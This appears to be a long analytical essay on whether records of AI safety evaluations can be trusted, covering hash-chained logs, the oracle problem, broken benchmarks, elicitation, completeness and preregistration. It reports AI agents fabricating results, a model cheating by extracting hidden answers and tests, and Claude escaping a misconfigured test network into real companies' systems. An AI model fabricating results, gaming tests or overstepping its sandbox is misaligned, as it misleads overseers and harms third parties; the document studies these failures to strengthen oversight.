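Lemieux's 2017 paper explains why in terms close to Duranti's. Reliability depends mainly on the procedures people use to create records, and a blockchain's design does not affect those procedures. In many systems, staff create the records in an ordinary database and put only the hashes on the blockchain, so errors and unauthorised entries in the database are hashed like any other entry.

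Permanence also makes mistakes harder to fix. Lemieux gives the example of a registry that misspells a new owner's name. The registry can add an entry transferring the property from the misspelled name to the correct one. But a later record, such as a car loan secured on the property, may cite the hash of the faulty entry, and the correction could invalidate that later record. A developer would face a similar problem if it corrected a test score that a release decision had already cited.

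A hash also proves nothing without the data it was computed from. Lemieux points out that a system which puts only hashes on a blockchain still needs someone to store the originals, unchanged, for as long as anyone may want to check them. If a developer logs the hash of its test transcripts and then loses the transcripts, nobody can use the hash to find out what the model did.

### The oracle problem

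Blockchain engineers call a version of this gap the oracle problem. Many blockchains run small programs, called smart contracts, that move money or update records when certain conditions hold. For example, a contract might pay a farmer if less than 50 mm of rain falls in June. Every computer on the network reruns the contract and must get the same result, so the contract can use only data already on the blockchain. A person or service, called an oracle, therefore has to report the rainfall to the blockchain.

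If 60 mm of rain fell but the oracle reports 40, every computer will check the oracle's signature, run the contract correctly and pay the farmer. Thousands of computers can agree on the payment when their only information about the rain is the oracle's report.

A common remedy is to take the median of reports from several oracles. Five weather stations might report 40, 58, 60, 61 and 62 mm. The median is 60, so the false report of 40 has no effect on the payment. If at most $k$ of $2k+1$ reports are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest reports. Three false reports out of five could still trigger the payment.

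This works only if the stations measure the rain separately. Five stations that copy their figure from one broken gauge will all report the same wrong figure. Similarly, a developer could have five employees sign the entry of 3 March. If all five took the number from the same results file, the extra signatures would protect against one employee's typing error, but not against a faulty scoring script or a false file.

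### Who else saw the test

Land and price records are often easier to check than records of safety tests, because other people know the facts. A family that lives on a plot will object when a stranger claims to own it. Traders can compare a reported price with the prices they see elsewhere.

US evidence law uses such shared knowledge. Under the federal rules, courts can admit a community's reputation about where land boundaries lie, if the reputation arose before the dispute. They can also admit market quotations that the public or a trade generally relies on, and relevant statements in property documents, unless later dealings with the property are inconsistent with those statements.

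A developer may be the only witness to its own test. Nobody outside the company saw what the model did on 1 March, and the people a false score would endanger have no way to detect it. Outsiders can test the released model, but it may differ from the checkpoint, and the developer may keep the 200 tasks secret. If the model solves 44 of 200 other tasks, outsiders have reason to question the original score of 24, but they haven't shown that it was false.

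Unlike a land sale, a safety test can be repeated. If the developer has kept the checkpoint, the tasks and the settings, an auditor can rerun the test and see whether the score comes out near 24. But the developer controls access to all three, so unless a law or contract obliges it to share them, it decides whether anyone else can rerun the test.

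## How can an authentic record of a safety evaluation be false or misleading?

If an auditor were able to rerun the test of 1 March and got a score far from 24, the auditor could not assume that anyone had lied. The developer might have made the number up, but it might also have tested the wrong checkpoint, misunderstood its own test setup, set tasks that nobody could solve, or given the model too few chances to show what it could do. It might even have measured everything well and drawn the wrong conclusion. The log's checks would pass in every case, because all of these things happen before anyone signs the entry.

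### A result that nobody measured

The simplest kind of false entry describes a test that never took place. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, describes an anonymous whistleblower's accusation that Delve, a startup that automates the paperwork for security audits, fabricated evidence that its customers met two widely used security standards. The whistleblower also accused Delve of sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. The accusations are unproven, and Delve denies them. If they are true, the reports were authentic but rested on invented evidence.

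If a developer uses AI agents to run its tests, an agent can invent a result without any person knowing. *PRBench* (2026) asked agents to reproduce the results of physics papers. In several tasks, the agent wrote plausible simulation code that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. Instead of finding the cause, the agent filled the output files with hardcoded values, simplified formulas or hand-fitted curves. The files had the right format, so it was hard to tell from them alone that the agent never ran the full computation. In one task, the agent wrote what looked like a complete implementation of the method, but the data in several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

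Estimates of how often AI agents invent results vary widely. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper about wrong numbers in research papers written by AI agents, cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its makers inspected. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) set agents 100 research tasks and found invented results rare. In one case it documents, an agent combining the findings of several published studies received a tool message that one study's figures were inside images the tool could not read, and that it could not "fabricate or estimate these numbers". The agent then made up the averages from scraps of text and an assumed baseline, and reported a statistically significant effect. It labeled the step a "reconstruction", so a careful reader of its code could have found out.

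A second check can catch such inventions. In the two research projects described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), subordinate agents invented or misstated results five times. The agent in charge, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. A developer could likewise compare every score with the raw output before signing.

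### A real score for the wrong model

*Beyond fabrication* distinguishes fabrication, where no experiment produced the reported number, from misattribution, where an experiment produced the number but a paper reports it for a different experiment, metric or run. It found no earlier study that measured how often each occurs.

Misattribution is probably harder for an outsider to catch than an invented score. To support an invented score of 24, a developer must also invent 200 transcripts or falsify passages in real ones. If it tested the wrong checkpoint instead, it already has 200 real transcripts containing 24 real successes, and their hash will match the one in the log.

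Suppose the developer saved a checkpoint in February and kept training the model. On 1 March, an engineer loaded the February file by mistake, so the score is correct only for the older model. The entry doesn't name a checkpoint, so readers will assume it describes the model released on 12 March. Adding a hash of the tested model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would make the claim more precise. An auditor who later obtained the released weights could check whether they matched the hash. But the engineer might still have loaded a different file from the one identified in the entry.

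Developers sometimes mix results from different models deliberately. Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the published results for Llama 4, a model Meta released in April 2025, "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each score may have been accurate for the model tested, but together the scores misled anyone who thought they described one model. A developer could similarly mislead readers of its safety log by testing several checkpoints and recording only the lowest score.

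### Conditions that everyone got wrong

An entry can also be false even though everyone who worked on it believed it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude, Anthropic's model, had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environments, had left the machines Claude worked on connected to the internet without either company knowing.

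In six runs, Claude got onto the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. Four of those runs involved the same organisation. Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company it was supposed to attack, found a real company with the same name, and took credentials from it. It also got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

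If Anthropic had logged one of these tests at the time, it would presumably have written something like "isolated environment, no internet access". Such an entry could have met all of Duranti's conditions for a reliable record and still been false.

The mistake went unnoticed for about three months after the earliest incidents in April. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Two days later Anthropic began to review its old transcripts, and it identified all three incidents the next day. The transcripts had contained the evidence all along, but nobody had read them closely enough to find it.

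Reading a sample of the transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find the six. An auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Testing the network connection before the evaluations started would have been much easier, and Anthropic lists carefully validating every route to the internet among the steps that could have exposed the problem sooner.

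### Broken tasks

Now suppose that the developer tested the right checkpoint under the right conditions, but 50 of the 200 tasks were unsolvable. The scoring script might have had the wrong answer stored for them, for example. The model could not have scored on those tasks however capable it was, so a fairer result is 24 of 150:

$$\frac{24}{200} = 12\% \qquad\qquad \frac{24}{150} = 16\%$$

The model is still below the 20% threshold, but much closer to it than the entry suggests. If 80 tasks were unsolvable, the score would be 24 of 120, or 20%, and the developer would have to add safeguards before release.

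Fifty broken tasks out of 200 may sound like unusually careless work, but carefully prepared tests have done worse. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI published it in 2024 after engineers had screened 1,699 problems for faults, with three engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second look at 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem this time. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

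- In 35.5%, the scoring was too narrow. One problem required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the scoring was too wide and checked for things the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the scoring also required fixes for two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

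OpenAI chose problems that its model tended to fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had a similar experience with FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that errors affected 42% of the problems, and that Epoch AI had corrected 135 of them and removed another 12. If 42% of the invented developer's tasks were unsolvable, excluding those 84 tasks would make the model's score 24 of 116, or about 21%.

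These two benchmarks measure general skill at programming and mathematics, so we can't use their error rates to estimate how many tasks in tests of dangerous capabilities are broken. Not every error makes a problem unsolvable. But thousands of people had reasons to examine these benchmarks and the faults still took a year or more to come out, while far fewer people would ever see a developer's 200 secret tasks.

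A test can also be too easy if the model saw the answers during training. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company considered almost impossible. The model's written reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. The problem description left out this detail, but the scoring required it. Seeing the answers in training makes a model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous capabilities. But it makes the model look safer in a test that counts refusals, because a model that saw the test's harmful requests in training may have learned to refuse those requests and few others.

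### One attempt or ten

Even when every task works, the score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out what a model can do. They can write better prompts, supply tools, or let the model try again. Suppose the developer gave the model one attempt at each of the 200 tasks. An auditor repeats the test with ten attempts per task, counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and finds that the model solves 46, or 23%, which is above the threshold.

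The two scores can describe the same model. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it solves the task at least once in ten attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^{10}$. For $p = 0.1$ this is about 65%. Suppose the model always solves 20 of the tasks, solves another 40 on one attempt in ten, and never solves the remaining 140. The expected number of solved tasks is then

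$$\text{one attempt:}\quad 20 + 40 \times 0.1 = 24$$

$$\text{ten attempts:}\quad 20 + 40 \times (1 - 0.9^{10}) \approx 46$$

The right number to compare with the threshold depends on how people could misuse the model. The result from ten attempts is the better guide if a person could keep asking and recognise a good answer. It overstates the danger if the person could not tell which of the ten answers was right, or if acting on a wrong one would end the project. Either choice could be defensible, but the entry of 3 March doesn't show which one the developer made.

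*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical review published by AI Lab Watch in 2025, gives examples of how much the testing method can change a score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. Meta used some cybersecurity tests to argue that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch adds that Meta's model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though the test didn't support it.

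These examples concern older models, and AI Lab Watch says it cherry-picked them because developers publish too little about their elicitation for a systematic comparison. Still, the invented case's jump from 12% to 23% is modest next to them. The errors can also add up. If 50 tasks were unsolvable and the model had ten attempts at each of the rest, its score would be 46 of 150, or about 31%.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not say how much this affected the results.

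### What counts as solving a task

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model was hard to score because it often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it put code into its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to score it. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested in the same setup.

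METR reported the results with these attempts counted as failures, counted as successes and left out. The last column below applies the same three choices to the invented test, assuming the model had also passed 18 more tasks by finding the stored answers.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 24 of 200 (12%) |
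| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 24 of 182 (13%) |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported | 42 of 200 (21%) |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also believes that the exact wording of the instructions can affect the amount of cheating.

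In the invented test, the choice of how to score cheating decides whether the developer has to add safeguards. Counting cheating as failure seems natural for most tasks, since a model that copies a stored answer hasn't shown that it could work the answer out. It is less natural for a test of hacking skill, where breaking into the test environment may demonstrate the capability that worries people. Either "24 of 200" or "42 of 200" would be a truthful record of the run, as long as the developer also logged the scoring rule. But if the developer chose the rule after seeing both numbers, the entry would be more misleading than a reader could tell from either number.

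METR's entry in such a log would have to be long, because METR published the three estimates, its reasons for distrusting them, and a conclusion that relied mainly on other evidence. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI capabilities. An outsider who saw only a signed statement that the model was below the threshold would not know that the main measurement had failed.

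### A conclusion the results do not support

Most of AI Lab Watch's criticism is about the step from results to conclusions. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model, and on three of them the model matched or clearly outperformed human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but could not yet do so. That may have been right, but OpenAI didn't explain how it got from the scores to that conclusion, or what scores would have led it to a different one.

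For one common type of conclusion, the support that the results give can be calculated. Suppose the developer adds another entry to its log:

> red-team test; 520 harmful requests; 0 harmful responses; safe to release

Assume that the test took place as described and the count is right. How much should the zero reassure anyone? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers by comparing two possibilities. Either the model has an unacceptable rate of harmful responses, $p_u$, or it has an acceptable one, $p_s$. The likelihood ratio for a clean result on $n$ independent requests is

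$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}$$

The unacceptable rate is in the numerator here, so a ratio below 1 is evidence of safety, and a ratio closer to 0 is stronger evidence.

Kaur's main example uses 520 requests, the size of a well-known public benchmark, with an unacceptable rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%. A model with the unacceptable rate would still produce a clean result about 59% of the time, because one harmful response in a thousand is easy to miss in 520 tries. A model with the acceptable rate would do so about 77% of the time. Dividing the first by the second gives

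$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.9995}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77$$

An outsider who thought the two possibilities equally likely before the test should now put the chance of the unacceptable rate at about 44%. Zero harmful responses is the most reassuring result this test could have produced. Kaur calls this limit the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget.

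The ceiling depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the same clean result gives a ratio of about 0.07, and an outsider who began with a 50% belief that the model's rate was unacceptable should end at about 7%. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks can provide good evidence about common failures, though weaker evidence about rare ones, and rejects the view that they are nearly worthless. Kaur calculates how many clean results a regulator would need if it started from even odds and considered releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. In each row, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

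| Unacceptable rate of harmful responses | Clean results needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 914 |
| 0.1% | 9,203 |
| 0.01% | 92,096 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is enough for the first row but far too few for the second. Some of the most serious harms, such as help with a biological weapon, might be rare enough to belong in the last row or beyond it. Kaur doesn't claim that they are, because nobody has measured those rates well.

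Even these numbers are optimistic for most real tests, because they are calculated as if the requests were independent. Testers often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. With 25 variations per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the responses, 520 requests provide only about as much information as 153 independent ones.

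The requests also have to resemble the ones the model will get in use. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison has limited bearing on deliberate misuse. Real attacks may look more like the benchmarks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare.

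The developer could have drawn a narrower conclusion than "safe to release" from its 520 clean responses. If the requests were independent, these results show with 95% confidence that the model's rate of harmful responses to similar requests is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Whether that is low enough depends on how many such requests the model will receive and how bad each failure would be. A model that receives a million of them could give about 5,700 harmful responses and still be within that limit.

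More skilful testing can raise the ceiling without thousands of extra requests. Consider a team of experts who adapt their attacks to the model's replies. If the team would break through an unsafe model's safeguards 90% of the time and a safe model's only 10% of the time, one failed campaign gives a ratio of

$$\frac{1-0.9}{1-0.1} = \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.11$$

which is far stronger evidence than the 520 clean responses. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the team sends, because each attack builds on the one before.

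The calculation also needs both percentages. If a team breaks through 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, its failure provides no evidence, because the ratio is 1. To estimate the rate for unsafe models, the developer can run the same campaign on a reference model that it knows has the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

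## Can a log show what was left out?

A log can mislead even if every entry in it is true, because the developer may have left something out. Suppose the testers actually gave the checkpoint the 200 tasks five times on 1 March, with different prompts and tools each time:

| Run | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 12% |
| B | 31 | 15.5% |
| C | 38 | 19% |
| D | 44 | 22% |
| E | 47 | 23.5% |

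The developer logs only run A. Its entry of 3 March, "24 of 200 solved", is accurate. The transcripts of run A support it, and an auditor who repeats the test with the same prompts and tools should get a score near 24. But runs D and E, which the log omits, passed the 20% threshold.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since they were added. It is complete if it has an entry for every event that the developer ought to record. Hash chains and Merkle trees protect only integrity. They could expose the deletion of an entry for run D, but they can't show that run D is missing if the developer never logged it. Numbering the entries doesn't help either, because an event that nobody logs leaves no gap in the numbers.

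In financial auditing, the international standard that Zhao cites distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the records include every event). To test for completeness, auditors start with outside evidence, such as a third party's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books. Auditors who have only the developer's log cannot do this, because they have no outside evidence to compare it with.

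Zhao proves that signatures can't make up for this. Take the claim "no run of this checkpoint reached 20%", and assume the following:

- The developer writes and signs its own records. It may leave out things it did, but it doesn't invent any.
- Records kept by independent parties are accurate, and the developer can't alter them.
- Those independent records would look the same if the developer had made one more run.

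The signed entries and the fingerprints that outsiders hold are the same whether run A was the only run or the developer made all five, because an unlogged run changes neither. The claim is true in one case and false in the other, so the only sound verdict is again "undecidable". Signatures and fingerprints alone can never support the claim that no violation occurred, however strong the signatures are and however many outsiders keep fingerprints.

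Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. If the developer had logged run D, that entry would have been enough, even with the other four missing. This assumes the developer doesn't invent results, which is a safer assumption than usual here because it has little reason to invent a result that counts against it. It could still have logged 44 by mistake, for example after testing the wrong checkpoint.

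Some violations are omissions, such as failing to get approval for a release. For these, Zhao adds the condition that the record where the approval should appear must be complete for the period. If the developer lost a week of approvals when it moved to a new database, an auditor who finds no approval for that week can criticise the record-keeping but can't conclude that nobody approved the release.

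### A second record

Zhao's third assumption fails if someone outside the developer's control records the runs. In one of Zhao's invented examples, a firm's AI agent keeps a signed log showing three emails with attachments sent to outside addresses. The log passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four such emails. The comparison reveals that the log is missing an email, but not why. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

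In an experiment that Zhao cites, Dai and colleagues tested a second record on aider, a program that lets an AI model edit software. In the 14 runs described earlier, aider added an invented report, attributed to the model, that every test had passed. In another 14, Dai and colleagues stopped aider from recording the model's first reply. Aider's own hash chain flagged none of the 28 runs, since it covered only what aider had written.

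An outside ledger flagged all 28. Dai and colleagues had placed one recorder between aider and the model to log every request and reply, and used another to log the processes aider started and the files it changed. They then compared the ledger with aider's own record. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission, and any model output found only in aider's record was an invention.

The 28-out-of-28 result is less impressive than it sounds, because Dai and colleagues planted the falsehoods themselves and call this their easiest test. In their harder tests, which are more informative, they fixed the comparison rules in advance, collected new runs that used a different company's model, and altered one item in each of 66 records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations, including 29 of the 30 omissions.

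The ledger also showed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another widely used program of this kind, accepts one action per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks again, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection in its record. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the saved record lacked actions that the model had requested. Everything in such a record is true, but readers can't tell from it that anything is missing.

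Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether each aider record was a faithful account of its run. One model called 7 of the 14 records with an omitted reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. The other called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither model could tell records with omissions from honest ones. They did much better with the invented report, which gave them something to read and doubt. The first model flagged it in all 14 runs and the second in 11.

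The ledger has important limits for safety evaluations. Dai and colleagues assume that whoever operates the test environment is honest. In their study the suspect was the software, but in the invented case it is the developer, which would also operate the ledger. They partly removed this assumption by retrieving the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the ledger exactly. A developer testing its own model is also the model provider, so its copies would not provide an independent check. A ledger also covers only runs made where its recorders are, so a developer could keep runs B to E out of it by making them on another machine.

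### Committing to the plan

Even if no outsider can watch the runs, the developer can say in advance which runs it will make. On 28 February it writes a test plan, logs it and sends the log's new fingerprint to an auditor. If it wants to keep the prompts secret until the auditor needs them, it can log a commitment instead of the plan. After the test, the auditor compares the results with the plan.

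How much this reveals depends on what the plan contains. The table shows what an auditor could detect on 9 March if the developer had logged only run A.

| Commitment made on 28 February | Does the comparison expose the selection? |
|---|---|
| Extra safeguards at 20% | No, because run A is below 20% |
| The 200 tasks | No, because run A used them |
| Run D's prompts and tools | Yes, if the entry identifies the ones that run A used |
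| Five runs, with all results logged by 8 March | Yes, because four results are missing |
| One run, with run A's prompts and tools | No, because the log matches the plan |

The plan needs a deadline, because without one the developer can always say that the other four results are on their way. It should also require an entry for every run that starts, including those that crash or that the testers stop early. Otherwise the developer can explain the four missing results as crashes. Even with both rules, the auditor learns only that results are missing, not that two of them passed the threshold. The auditor should conclude that the developer hasn't shown the model to be below 20% and must explain the missing results.

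The plan also has to specify how to combine the scores. The five scores average 36.8 tasks, or 18.4%, which is below the threshold, but the highest is 47, or 23.5%, which is above it. Even if the developer logs every run, it can get the result it wants by choosing between the average and the maximum after seeing the scores.

The last row of the table is the hard case. The developer promises one run, makes five and logs only the one it likes. It could also make all five in February and then write the plan around the lowest score. An auditor can prevent this by supplying new tasks after receiving the plan, but the developer could still attempt those tasks five times before reporting. Hardware that records each run might expose the extra attempts, if the developer has no other hardware to run the model on.

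Hidden repetition can also turn luck into evidence. Take a model that needs extra safeguards but has a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold in any one run, and suppose that a safer model always scores below it. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs makes the dangerous model look safe is

$$1 - 0.9^{k}$$

The same logged result then supports very different conclusions depending on how many times the developer tried. The last column assumes the outsider began with even odds.

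| Runs made, best one logged | Chance that the dangerous model gets a passing entry | Outsider's belief that the model is dangerous, after seeing the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% |
| 20 | 88% | 47% |

After 20 hidden runs, the entry has almost no value as evidence. An outsider who doesn't know how many runs there were can't tell which row applies.

### Receipts for every planned run

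In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) built a system around such a plan. They distinguish sufficiency, which is whether the saved evidence is enough to recompute a reported result, from coverage, which is whether the saved records are the whole set that the experimenters committed to. They tested the system on a simulated market in which AI agents buy and sell hotel rooms.

Zhu and Chang began with 1,392 records of earlier simulated sales. Their software recomputed every result it was supposed to recompute. For 792 of the records, it had to start from the AI models' saved output, because running a model again may produce different text. The software's verdicts also matched all five from an earlier audit by hand. One was that a comparison between two groups of sellers was invalid because the groups had made their offers in different formats. Zhu and Chang caution that these matches show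 only that the software applies the audit's rules faithfully, not that the rules are right.

By Zhu and Chang's count, a generic signed receipt settles none of the 12 kinds of claim they consider, because it leaves out details such as how much the buyer privately valued the room. But even their fuller records could not establish coverage for the 1,392 sales, because they reconstructed the plans after the runs, and a plan written afterwards will naturally list the runs that somebody kept.

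So before running 30 new transactions, they signed a list of all 30 and had outside services timestamp it. Five milliseconds later, they issued the first of 30 signed tickets, one for each transaction. Each transaction had to end with a signed receipt, whether or not the buyer accepted the offer. There were 24 acceptances and 6 rejections, and the software confirmed that nothing was missing.

Then they withheld the last receipt. The remaining 29 still formed a valid chain, so a check of integrity alone would have passed. The software returned "inconclusive" for coverage because one ticket had no receipt, and it withdrew its approval of the overall accounts. The whole system added about 0.02% to the models' running time.

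A developer would need this to expose the five-run selection, provided that it promised five runs. It does not cover runs outside the plan. Zhu and Chang acknowledge that no system of receipts can detect a transaction that never reaches the party issuing the tickets, and every pass from their software carries a note that it applies only to the committed set. One operator also held all the keys in their experiment, so the roles were separated technically but not organisationally. A developer that issued its own tickets would have the same weakness.

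Another approach is to have someone other than the party under examination sign the records. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that whenever an AI agent uses an outside service, the service signs a receipt for what it observed. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge or alter a receipt, because they don't have the service's signing key.

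This is an improvement in who vouches for each record, but it doesn't guarantee a complete set. An agent that acts without calling any service produces no receipts, so its owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. A service might also cooperate with whoever runs the agent. Even when all the receipts exist, the owner may not get them. Figuera gives the example of a log operator that returns 10 receipts when there are 20. All 10 pass every check, but an inclusion proof shows only that a given receipt is in the log, so the proofs don't reveal that the other 10 are missing.

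Figuera lists three ways to close this last gap. The log operator can sign a statement that its answer is exhaustive up to a given log size, which would at least make the operator accountable if the statement is false. The owner can download the whole log and search it. Or services can send each receipt to several independent logs, so that one dishonest operator can't hide it. The current design includes none of these, and Figuera reports that no services have adopted the design.

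A cloud company that rents computers to the developer would be the natural outside witness for safety evaluations. It could sign a receipt for each block of computing time. If it signed receipts for five blocks and the log showed only one result, there would be reason to ask what the other four were used for. But the company may not know which jobs were safety tests, and a developer with its own data centre doesn't need a cloud company.

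### What happened when medicine tried this

Medical researchers have years of experience with public commitments. A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and researchers who can choose among them afterwards have a good chance of finding one that favours the treatment. Trial registries are meant to prevent this by having researchers publish a dated entry that names the primary outcome, by which they will judge the treatment, and the secondary outcomes.

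*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

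Of the 25 trials in the later group, 12 found a significant benefit on an outcome related to heart disease other than the primary one. If the researchers hadn't had to declare a primary outcome in advance, they might have been able to present those 12 trials as successes.

Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop. They rule out some other explanations, such as a change in the use of placebos, since researchers compared the drug with a placebo about as often before 2000 (60% of trials) as after (64%). But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder to show that a new treatment helps, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Every registered trial in the sample is also a later one, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000.

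The study is also an imperfect test of early commitment. In Kaplan and Irvin's table, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so researchers must have registered many of them after the trial had started. Registering late may still have stopped them from choosing an outcome after seeing the final results, but it is a weaker commitment than registering a plan before the first patient enrols.

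Studies in other fields don't show the same pattern. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (2009) found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the drug. One explanation it offers is that researchers registered promising trials early. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* (2023) found no lower share of positive results among preregistered studies. Those studies also had larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect, so more true positives could have offset a drop in false positives. The evidence that registration by itself reduces favourable results is mixed.

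One reason may be that researchers can register one thing and report another. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked for this in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each of the 67 reports with the plan from before the trial began. They counted declared changes to outcomes as correct reporting, since researchers are allowed to make changes if they say so in the report.

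| | Number | Correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes | 97 | 76% |
| Planned secondary outcomes | 818 | 55% |

The reports also included 365 new outcomes that were not labeled as new. In all, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. The journals published these discrepancies even though anyone could read the dated plans in the registries, and all five journals were listed as endorsing guidelines that require researchers to report such changes.

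Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could compare a report with its registration and protocol. Readers can, but the comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial, and a second researcher and then a senior academic checked each one. Few doctors reading about a new drug will do that. *JAMA*'s editors said they already checked carefully for discrepancies, yet 11 of the 13 trials they published in those six weeks needed a correction letter.

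Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals 58 letters about the discrepancies, and the journals published 23. Two of the five journals rejected every letter they received. The team put all its findings on its own website, but people who read the other 35 trials in the journals would have seen no correction there.

The researchers' replies, which Goldacre and colleagues analysed in a companion paper, show how a dated commitment can fail to constrain what researchers report. Some researchers thought it was acceptable to specify the outcomes after the trial had begun. One trial had several conflicting sets of "pre-specified" outcomes in different public places, so its researchers could point to whichever set matched the report. A developer could do the same by logging several test plans. An auditor could count the plans in a single log, but plans spread over several logs would be harder to find.

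A developer's test plan could be much easier to check than a trial's. Goldacre and colleagues needed hours because researchers describe their outcomes in ordinary prose and often change the wording. Zhu and Chang's software checked its 30 transactions in about 32 milliseconds because the plan was a structured list and each receipt named its item. If a developer publishes its plan in that form, a program can report on 9 March that four of five results are missing.

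Someone still has to run the program and have the standing to ask about the four runs. And a program can only apply the plan's definitions, which may be less clear than their writers think. Zhu and Chang informally asked a language model to read their specification and predict the verdicts in 11 cases, and it got 3 right. Some of the researchers who wrote to Goldacre and colleagues defended missing results by saying that the outcomes belonged to a special category they didn't have to report. A developer could similarly say that runs B to E were "debugging". If the plan defines a run as any occasion on which the model attempts the tasks, that excuse fails. If the plan doesn't define "run", the auditor will have to read the transcripts of all four to judge the excuse, and will need the developer's permission to do so.

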